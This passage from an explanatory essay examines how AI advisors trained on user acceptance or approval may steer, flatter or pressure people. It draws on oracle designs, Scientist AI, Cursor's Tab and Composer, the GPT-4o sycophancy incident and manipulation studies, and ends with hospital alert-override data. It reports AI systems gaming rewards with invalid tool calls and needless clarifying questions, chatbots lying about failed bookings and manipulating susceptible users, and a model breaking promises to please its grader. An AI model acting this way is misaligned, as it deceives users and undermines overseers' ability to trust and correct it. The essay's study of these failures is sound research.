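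This does no harm on the ward, and 0.25 may even be the more useful number. It is more worrying when any of several forecasts would come true if the pair made it, because they can settle on one that nobody chose. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Hiding any one answer makes less difference as the number of oracles grows.

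A single operator can cause the same problem by asking again. Staff who get no forecast will be tempted to rephrase the question, and the second answer affects the outcome the system uses to score the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting the question to a second oracle after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that learns how the real world works and then picks the answer that would be best in an imagined world where its screen stays blank. People in that world may also turn to a second oracle when they see the blank screen, which makes the answers harder to interpret.

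One suggested fix is to have the oracle assume that nobody will read any of its answers. *Oracle paper* replies that this describes a very odd world. With a 1% erasure rate, three answers in a row are erased only one time in a million, and the oracle would be predicting the behavior of a very frustrated user. The post instead recommends making erasures rarer and asking each question only once. Two vendors could also share one random draw, so that both forecasts are erased together. That's easy within a hospital, but much harder between competing companies that sell forecasts to the same traders.

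Oracles can also influence one another over time. Commenters on *Contest* worried about oracles that predict what people will write months later. If a harmful AI system arose in the meantime, it could write the text, and the oracle would deliver it to people in the present. A chain of overlapping oracles could carry such a message back over many years. The proposed precaution is for users of an oracle that looks *N* days ahead to consult no oracles for *N* days after an erasure. This breaks the chain but does not help if the harmful system appears within those *N* days.

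### Limiting what the advisor can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, is meant to be safe because it can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider harmless. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. People always read its answers, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards.

This limits how the oracle can steer outcomes but doesn't remove its incentive to do so. If the oracle has to pick next week's best-performing stock and gets a larger reward the higher its pick ranks, it gains by naming a stock that buyers will then push up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

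The list of possible answers has to stay short, and splitting a question between oracles can get around that limit. Suppose designers are confident that no five-bit message is dangerous but want an answer from 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. Two oracles could each supply five bits. If nobody can grade the first half until the second arrives, the oracles may produce halves that are harmless separately but form a dangerous message together. The design is safe only if users can check each part before asking for the next.

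Many hospital alerts are already low-bandwidth, meaning they can show only a few fixed messages. A program that can show only "possible sepsis" can't frighten a nurse with its wording. But it can still alert too often, and if its training rewarded it when nurses acted on its alerts, it could pressure them by repeating the message.

### Training on a fixed record

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting how the AI is trained, while letting people read every answer that passes a safety check. Its design, Scientist AI, is built around a model called the Predictor, which takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. The danger is that a predictor could make its own forecasts come true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit behind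 the project, gives the example of a Brazil footballer who wants to forecast a World Cup match accurately, and can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. The training is meant to ensure that the Predictor is never rewarded for influencing outcomes in this way.

Each training run uses a *fixed dataset*, a set of records completed before the run begins. The Predictor is trained to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from those records and stated starting assumptions. The records separate measurements from claims. A temperature of 39.2°C is entered as a fact, but if a doctor notes that she suspects an infection, the only fact entered is that she wrote the note. The Predictor still has to estimate whether the patient has an infection. If this separation works, it should help with the fault in Epic's older sepsis model,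 which had learned to detect clinicians' suspicions.

In *consequence-invariant training*, developers never use the effects of a system's released answers to reward or select it. This rule applies to measuring error, updating the model, and choosing between *checkpoints*, the copies saved during training. The vendor who tried three forecasts on different wards and kept the one with the smallest error would break the rule, even if each version had learned only from old records, because the winning version did better by changing what clinicians did. Under the rule, developers may compare versions only by how well they fit the fixed records.

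The Predictor treats each released answer as an *intervention*, something set from outside. High forecasts usually go to very sick patients, so a model that treated its own forecast of 0.4 as evidence might raise its estimate of how sick this patient was. When the forecast is treated as an intervention, it changes only the Predictor's predictions about what happens next, such as extra checks by the nurses. Researchers write this as do(*Q̃* = 0.4), where *Q̃* is the released answer. The Predictor can forecast the effects of such a release, but it gets no training signal from them.

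A separate program called the *Scaffold* determines what to release, using written rules that people can audit. It searches for a forecast that the Predictor would still give once people had read it. In the ward example, that forecast is 0.25. The Scaffold also queries the Predictor for how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of harms the designers listed, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the Scaffold returns the word "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance of harm if the user sees that figure, so the Scaffold withholds it.

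This check assumes that silence is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where silence is also risky need separate analysis. A sepsis ward is one such setting.

### Knowing the consequences without earning from them

The system can still learn about its effects later, despite the fixed dataset. When people observe what followed a released answer, they may add it to a larger dataset for a *future* training run, as ordinary evidence. Consequence-invariant training therefore lets the system learn about the consequences of its answers without being rewarded for them. The new records could include uptake, such as whether the nurse followed the advice.

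The design needs such records. Suppose the hospital's dataset shows that 40% of patients deteriorate without a forecast and 16% after a forecast of 0.4. If the deterioration rate changes linearly with the forecast, those two facts are enough to recover the line 0.4 − 0.6*p*, and the Scaffold can calculate 0.25 at once. Ordinary retraining, which ignored the effect of the forecast, reached 0.25 only after several swings. The Scaffold is faster because it uses records of what was announced and what people did about it, which strict blinding would have hidden. A counterfactual oracle could not have learned the line, because it never trains on the nights when clinicians read its forecasts.

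Within one run, the Predictor gains nothing by shaping the data that a later version will receive. But the rule applies only to the training process, so between runs a company could still drop the products its customers ignored. Over many generations, this could favor persuasive advisors just as a reward for uptake would.

The Predictor also gives probabilities, which a person or another system has to turn into advice. If a chatbot trained to please users puts "25%" into words, its wording is subject to the incentive that the Predictor avoided.

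Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. If the labels of futures that are equally likely under the starting assumptions are swapped, training should behave in exactly the same way, apart from the swap. Their example is a number that moves up or down one step at a time, with odds that depend on the prediction. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot push the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally toward −5. It could still push the number toward zero, which the swap leaves in place. How much protection the definition gives depends on how many such swaps exist, and the paper leaves that question open.

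### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Even if no reward favors steering, training might produce a dangerous model by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of this. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after the Scaffold's safety check, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The bound is

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

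Both numbers depend on grouping all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the model's settings are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. If no band had more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion before training, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

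The proof is short because the bound is a weighted average over the bands, but its assumptions are harder to establish. Training must not concentrate heavily on the dangerous Predictors, and every band must contain few of them. Bengio and colleagues argue that the ban on rewarding consequences makes the first condition likely, since training then has no direct signal toward harm. Their argument also requires the starting assumptions and the data to be neutral, and the ideal Predictor to be safe behind the same check. Nobody can directly calculate how heavily training concentrates on dangerous Predictors or how rare they are in each band. Researchers could refute a low estimate of *R*<sub>shell</sub> by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

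Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and to seriously harm 100 users it would have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only for scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A real network's errors would probably be far from independent, since a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that training hardly penalizes.

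The bound is also aimed at large harms that take sustained deception. It gives little assurance about an advisor that makes every warning slightly too alarming, because none of the resulting harms is rare or hard to bring about. The simpler rule that nobody may reward or select a model for how people respond is the part of the design that helps against pressure to exaggerate.

### When several answers would come true

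The Scaffold has nothing to choose if only one forecast would be accurate once people read it. In Heitzig's example, there are three such forecasts. A founder asks for the chance that her startup will succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number correct. An oracle that picks one is therefore choosing the startup's chance of success, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use whatever discretion it has.

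His remedy is to report a range. A range is self-consistent if the resulting chance stays inside it whichever part of it a reader adopts, and if it contains nothing beyond what such readings can produce. Usually several ranges qualify, so the oracle must report the smallest. A standard result, the Knaster–Tarski theorem, guarantees that a smallest one exists. (Requiring a single unbroken range relaxes the definition slightly, because the oracle then fills any gaps.)

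The smallest range is simple to calculate when higher forecasts lead to higher chances and announcing a range never leads to a chance outside the span of those its individual numbers would produce. The calculation starts with the chance if the oracle gives no answer, finds what the chance would be if the oracle announced that number, and repeats this with each new number until the numbers settle. The range runs from the starting number to the final one. Heitzig's formula for the startup gives a 40% chance without an answer. Announcing 40% would lower it to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and the sequence ends at 10%. The smallest range is therefore 10% to 40%, even when the formula also lets a wide range unsettle the founder. A broader version, which must include every number that would come true if announced, gives 10% to 90%.

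The table compares the designs and gives the resulting chances, calculated from Heitzig's formula. The entry for the Scaffold assumes that its designers listed the startup's failure as a harm to avoid.

| Design | What the founder hears | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 31% |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold | 90% | 90% |
| Heitzig's smallest range | 10% to 40% | 22% |
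| Heitzig's broader range | 10% to 90% | 41% |

The Scaffold's answer is accurate and gives the founder the best outcome, but only because the designers decided in advance that failure was the harm to avoid. If they had listed reckless investment instead, the same rule might have returned 10%. Bengio and colleagues accept this as long as the criterion is explicit and open to audit. Heitzig proposes his rule for the same step because, under it, neither the system nor its auditors have anything to decide in a particular case.

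That neutrality hurts the founder, whose chance of success falls from 40% to 22% when she asks and hears "10% to 40%". Heitzig acknowledges that he wants to remove the choice and not the influence, but a rule chosen without regard to outcomes can still lead to a bad one. Someone must also choose between the smallest range and the broader one, which gives some of the discretion to whoever writes the rule. The method seems better suited to the ward, where it would report 16% to 40% if clinicians' response to a range falls between their responses to the numbers in it. From that range, they can see how bad things could be if they relax and how much extra care could help.

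### What exists so far

Armstrong and O'Rourke used a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units and wrote the rule for how the public reacted to it. Their experiment shows that erasure training can produce a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it, when reactions are simple and the scorer is secure. It doesn't test whether a more capable model would remain indifferent to what people do with its published answers.

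Scientist AI exists mainly as a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what sorting records into facts and claims must achieve, but they present no finished algorithm for it and no trained Predictor. They don't want to start from an existing language model, though they suggest that retraining one with their method could give early evidence about safety and accuracy. Their guarantee applies to one Predictor at a time and doesn't cover several that influence one another.

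Heitzig has computed his ranges using invented formulas that specify exactly how people would respond to every possible announcement. A real oracle would have to learn those responses from data. He lists this as an open problem, because each question yields an outcome only for the answer people received.

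## What happens when systems are trained on acceptance

Few developers have tried to keep users' reactions from affecting reward, and some deliberately base reward on them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a program called Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves her cursor, Tab predicts what she will do next, and she can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a very large record of programmers' responses to train on.

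### A reward that taught restraint

In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe, Tab earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion and loses 0.25 when she rejects it. Showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the best policy is to show nothing whenever the chance is lower. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

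The penalty for rejections produces this restraint. If Cursor gave a reward of 1 for each acceptance and no penalty for a rejection, the expected reward for a suggestion would be *p*, the probability of acceptance. Because *p* is never negative, training would push Tab to interrupt at every keystroke. If Cursor rewarded only a high acceptance rate, training would push Tab to suggest only near-certain completions, such as a closing bracket.

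Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning. The method requires data from the current version of the model, so the company repeatedly releases new versions to users and trains on the users' responses. Each cycle of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. Consequence-invariant training would rule out this procedure.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate is 28% higher. Users therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. If the old accept rate had been 25%, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 28%.

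Rewarding a system when people accept its suggestions therefore doesn't always teach it to pester them. But Tab has few ways to pester a programmer, because it can choose only which code to show and when. It can't, for example, tell her that she will regret ignoring a suggestion.

### The pull toward small offers

Acceptance is a more reliable guide to whether to show a suggestion than to which one to show. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested both uses on records from 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot. The programmers had accepted roughly a fifth of the about 169,000 code suggestions they saw. The signal worked well as a filter. A model that predicted acceptance could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers would have rejected about 95% of those anyway.

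The researchers then used predicted acceptance to rank suggestions for 164 programming problems with known solutions. For each problem, the candidates were the correct solution cut off at every possible point, so a good ranking would put the complete solution first. When the model had the task description and at least one line of code, it gave the top score to a candidate that ended within the first fifth of the solution on more than 60 problems. On at least 40, the top-scoring candidate was just the first token, which is often no longer than a word.

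Longer suggestions have more chances to contain an error. Suppose each line of a ten-line suggestion has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the programmer accepts only if every line she sees is right. She accepts the first line alone 95% of the time, but all ten lines only 60% of the time. Under Tab's simplified reward, the single line gets an average reward of 0.70 and the full solution 0.35, although the full solution saves her far more work. A reward that grows with the length of the accepted code can correct this, which may be one reason Cursor's real reward depends on size. Mozannar and colleagues add that their predictor was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may account for part of the bias toward short suggestions.

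A rejection can also have little to do with the code. In earlier work, the same team asked 21 programmers to label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptance from about 62% to 84%. A system trained on raw acceptance will treat good suggestions as bad ones when programmers reject them because of timing.

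### How Composer avoided being marked down

Cursor has since applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The gains are small, and the company gives no margins of error. But an edit's survival is a better signal than a keypress, because the user has had a chance to run the code.

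Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. The developers originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. A discarded example has no effect on training, much like a reward of zero, which is better than the penalty for a failed task. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

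The other trick was harder to tell apart from good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Users often want that, and the developers wanted it too when a request was ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. The developers were monitoring that share, so they noticed the fall and changed the reward to stabilize it.

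Composer asks questions and Tab withholds suggestions for the same reason, which is that the safe option earns zero reward while the risky one can earn a negative reward. Tab's restraint is desirable because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion and can keep typing, but Composer's user has asked for work, and a needless question delays it. An advisor with a similar reward might learn to hedge, ask for more details or refer everyone to a doctor, because users can't reject advice it never gave. A developer who watched only for pushy messages would miss this excessive caution.

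Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done notice when it doesn't get done, and each trick then reveals a flaw that developers can fix. This argument is persuasive for code. It depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state, and on users finding out within an hour or so that something is wrong.

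### Approval without a check

A programmer can test a suggested edit by running the code, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop a medicine usually has no comparable test before she acts. The developer can then learn from her approval whether the answer pleased her, but much less about whether it was right. In the wording example, even a reward for outcomes favored alarming wording once users couldn't judge the advice.

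On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the ratings-based reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

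User acceptance also influenced the model through the people who chose between versions, so removing the ratings from the reward would not have kept them out of the release decision. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to withdraw the update.

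This case is weaker evidence about training than it may seem, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't publish a measurement of the ratings' separate effect. Ratings also record whether users approved of a response, not whether they followed the advice. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives cleaner evidence about one such approval signal. Developers of a live assistant trained a reward model to predict "Love Reactions" from users, and across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of reactions that followed. The developers warn that the signal would mainly reward a positive tone if used alone, and they combine it with checks on accuracy and safety.

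Researchers also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from rewards. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved stage of fully open training pipelines and attributes it mainly to the early ones, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate sample answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed earlier findings. In one set of human preference data, agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. One team found sycophancy in models before any training on preferences, but a later check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce that result.

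This work mostly concerns annotators' judgments, so the thumbs-up signal may still have contributed to what happened in April 2025. But given these findings, a developer probably couldn't get rid of flattery just by keeping users' reactions out of the reward.

### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of user ratings by simulating the users with a language model, which also produced the ratings. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training. After each batch of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated. The models are old now, but the experiment is still the clearest demonstration of how a chatbot can learn to treat people differently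 according to how they will rate it.

In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement and the rest reward sound advice. The chatbot learned to identify that 2% from information about their character and past conversations, and it gave nearly everyone else appropriate answers.

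Training on ratings rewards this kind of targeting because a chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of 98% of its users, while one that encouraged only the susceptible would keep the approval of both groups. It would also look safe on average, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Preventing the running system from seeing whether users took its advice would have left the behavior in place.

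In the setting closest to advice, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoke for the first time. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks and made the harmful choice much more likely, which is steering in the strict sense. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic, and it shows only what happens if harmful choices lead to better ratings.

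Another chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked being told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the data, although they did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests.

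Whether a user can check a claim depends partly on timing. The traveler with the false booking will find out at the airport, but she gives her rating before that, which is why some designs collect feedback only after the consequences are known. Checking also depends on the user's time and knowledge, even for code, which is easy to check only for someone who has both. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training models on the judgments of real annotators led the models to mislead those annotators about factual and coding questions.

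*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used choices instead of ratings, training language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. A purchase is much closer to taking advice than a thumbs-up is, but these buyers were simulated too, and they could not return a product that didn't match its description.

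### Training on whether the user was convinced

The best evidence from real people concerns political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk to chatbots told to persuade them, and asked how much they agreed with a political statement before and after. The team then trained a reward model, a program that predicted how much a reply would shift the user's opinion, on 56,283 of these conversations. In later conversations, a chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

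This moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale with two open models from Meta's Llama family. The smaller model, which can run on a laptop, went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one commercial version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, averaging 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts differ less from one another, so there is less to gain by choosing between them.

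The more persuasive replies contained more factual claims, about one extra per conversation for the Llama models, but the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect, not the source of the added persuasion. When told to use made-up information, the largest Llama model made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Unlike selecting replies for persuasiveness, training the models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made their claims more accurate and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

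The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this work and a study by Hong and colleagues in concluding that training on whether users were convinced can make models more persuasive. It also finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. People in the experiments were paid to take part in the conversation, whereas people at home can leave it. The chatbots were also told to persuade, so the results show how much a reward for being convincing adds to that ability, but they don't show that an advisor told to inform would start trying to persuade.

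### Pressure, flattery and facts

Some of these studies are more relevant than others to the worry that advisors will pressure people. Flattery goes along with what the user already wants, while pressure pushes her toward what the advisor recommends. Flattery can do great harm, as the therapy chatbot shows, but a finding that training on ratings produces flattery is not evidence that training on uptake produces alarmist advice. Offering extra facts differs from both, since a true and relevant fact gives the user a better reason to take the advice. A stream of claims that she has no time to check falls somewhere between informing her and pressuring her.

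*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes earlier persuasion experiments for not tracking how often models resort to manipulative cues. *CogManip*, by Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), does score such tactics separately. It put 13 models through 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user, and a judging model rated 15 tactics from 0 to 10. Flattering feedback averaged above 3, while false urgency and emotional blackmail averaged below 1. Yet emotional blackmail had the strongest link with users giving up their own judgment. The study compared finished models under assigned objectives, so it doesn't show whether rewarding uptake during training would make the rarer tactics more common.

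| Study | What earned reward | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Ratings from simulated users | Agreement, encouragement of harm, lying, and talking users out of a booking |
| El and Zou | Simulated sales, votes and engagement | Deception, disinformation and populist rhetoric |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Predicted change in real people's opinions | Change of opinion, and the number and accuracy of claims |
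| Yue and colleagues | Nothing, since they trained no model | Flattery and pressure, scored separately |

Among the training studies, the booking chatbot came closest to pressuring people, by stalling or discouraging customers to avoid a bad rating. By contrast, the algorithm in the small diabetes trial sent fewer messages about harm over time, but people had written the messages in advance, so it could not invent more frightening ones. To settle the question, an experiment would need to reward a chatbot when people actually take its advice, let it choose its own words, and count its warnings.

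### Pursuing a reward that nobody has given

Each behavior so far came from a signal that the training process received. A capable model might also form a belief about what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards, and act on that belief. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study done at Apollo Research, a safety research organization, with OpenAI.

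A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore set the two in conflict. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the models had no behavior to imitate. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards would have been easier, but models sometimes recognize that as a test.

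Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task that it could finish only with that tool. The researchers tested versions saved early and late in one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The models' beliefs about the grader affected their behavior much more late in training. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

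The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents, so most of the effect came from the other copy, which became honest after learning that honesty was rewarded. This suggests that a developer could improve a model's conduct by changing what it believes about its grader, which is encouraging, but honesty of this kind would last only as long as the model held that belief.

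The result matters for blinding because the documents changed the models' behavior by changing what they believed, without delivering any reward. A developer could remove every sign of whether users took an advisor's advice from its training, and the advisor might still have read in ordinary training text that companies value engagement and obedient customers. If training on other tasks had taught it to serve its grader, it might then push users to comply to satisfy a grader that was not assessing compliance.

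That last step is an inference. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, on mostly short programming tasks, and had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results. Nobody has yet tried the method on advice. An experiment could teach one copy of a chatbot that its grader rewards it when users obey and that its users want candor, teach another copy the opposite, and compare how each speaks to a patient who has said no.

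## What hospitals do with records of ignored alerts

Hospitals have kept records of refused advice for more than twenty years. When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering software may warn her about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. She can change the order or dismiss the warning and proceed, which is called an *override*. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, so no training process adjusts them to get doctors to accept them more often. But hospital staff read the logs, and some respond by cutting the alerts that doctors ignore, while others press doctors to ignore fewer.

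### What an override rate measures

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of logs of overridden alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists and doctors who checked overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines judged from 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate.

A hospital therefore learns very little from its override rate alone. The table shows four kinds of alert from the review. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate. The figures for kidney alerts come from a different study than those for the other three kinds.

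| What the alert warns about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 81.9% | 96.5% | 3 |
| Drug the patient already takes | 51.9% | 98.0% | 1 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 68.2% | 62.0% | 26 |
| Dose unsuited to the patient's kidneys | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |

Doctors were almost always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. The two look alike in a log because doctors overrode about four in five of each.

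Each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override, so these judgments vary too. In one intensive care study, reviewers approved none of the overrides of interaction alerts, and in another they approved 82%. Reviewers within a team usually agreed closely, so the gap probably comes from differences in the criteria or the alerts rather than careless judging.

Doctors who override an alert sometimes still follow part of its advice. They most often explained an override by saying they would monitor the patient, and others wrote that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Both entries count as overrides even when the doctor follows through.

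Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied 2.7 million alerts at a hospital in Seoul, where doctors overrode 61.9%. The study counted a pregnancy warning as overridden unless the doctor deleted the order, so a doctor who confirmed that her patient wasn't pregnant and then went ahead would be counted the same way as one who never read the warning. The software showed its warnings beneath the order and didn't prompt doctors for a reason, so the researchers could not tell how many overrides were appropriate.

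### Tired doctors or poor alerts?

People who work on these systems usually blame high override rates on *alert fatigue*. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two meanings of the phrase in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which a clinician gets more warnings than she has time to sort. The other is desensitization, in which she stops responding to a warning because she has seen it so often. Removing uninformative alerts would help an overloaded clinician, while a desensitized one might respond better to a warning that looked new.

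The researchers tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, for things like vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no difference, and acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time.

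That pattern fits overload from the alerts themselves rather than from a busy schedule. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts. A declined reminder often comes back at the next visit, so ignoring reminders may cause repeats as well as result from them. The Seoul records also suggest desensitization. Overrides there rose after about a year, and the average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

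Many ignored alerts are poor. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, attribute high override rates for allergy alerts largely to warnings about patients who are unlikely to react. The software often treats a whole family of drugs as one allergen, and allergy lists are often wrong. In one study they describe, 55 patients returned to a medical center within a year of a skin test that showed no penicillin allergy, and staff again recorded 20 of them as allergic without good reason. A doctor who overrides a penicillin alert for one of those patients is using good judgment.

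Poor alerts can also cause the fatigue. Research on alarms in other industries has found that people respond less to an alarm once they learn it is often false, and a doctor who has dismissed forty pointless warnings may dismiss the next one unread. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for harm to patients found more adverse drug events with inappropriate overrides. Légat and colleagues found only one study of the consequences of overriding allergy alerts, and in it overrides seldom led to harm.

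### Cutting the alerts that doctors ignore

If most overrides of an alert are appropriate, the obvious response is to remove it or narrow the rule that triggers it. Légat and colleagues describe hospitals that reduced the number of allergy warnings by dropping those about inactive ingredients, and they recommend that staff regularly check trigger rules against the logs. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and drugs outside the hospital's approved list, since doctors usually have good reasons to override those.

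A hospital that chose which alerts to remove by override rates alone would make serious mistakes. If it removed the two most-ignored kinds in the table, it would lose the allergy alerts, with little harm, but also the kidney alerts, which still led doctors to change about 22 orders in every hundred. It would keep the warnings about duplicate drugs, even though 98% of those overrides were appropriate. Cursor's Tab, the code editor's suggestion program, learned to hide suggestions that programmers were likely to reject. A programmer who misses a useful suggestion can still write the line herself, but a patient whose doctor never sees a kidney warning may get too much of a drug.

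Pruning alerts puts no pressure on anyone and gives doctors fewer useless interruptions. But to do it well, a hospital needs both the record of overrides and a sample of reviewed charts.

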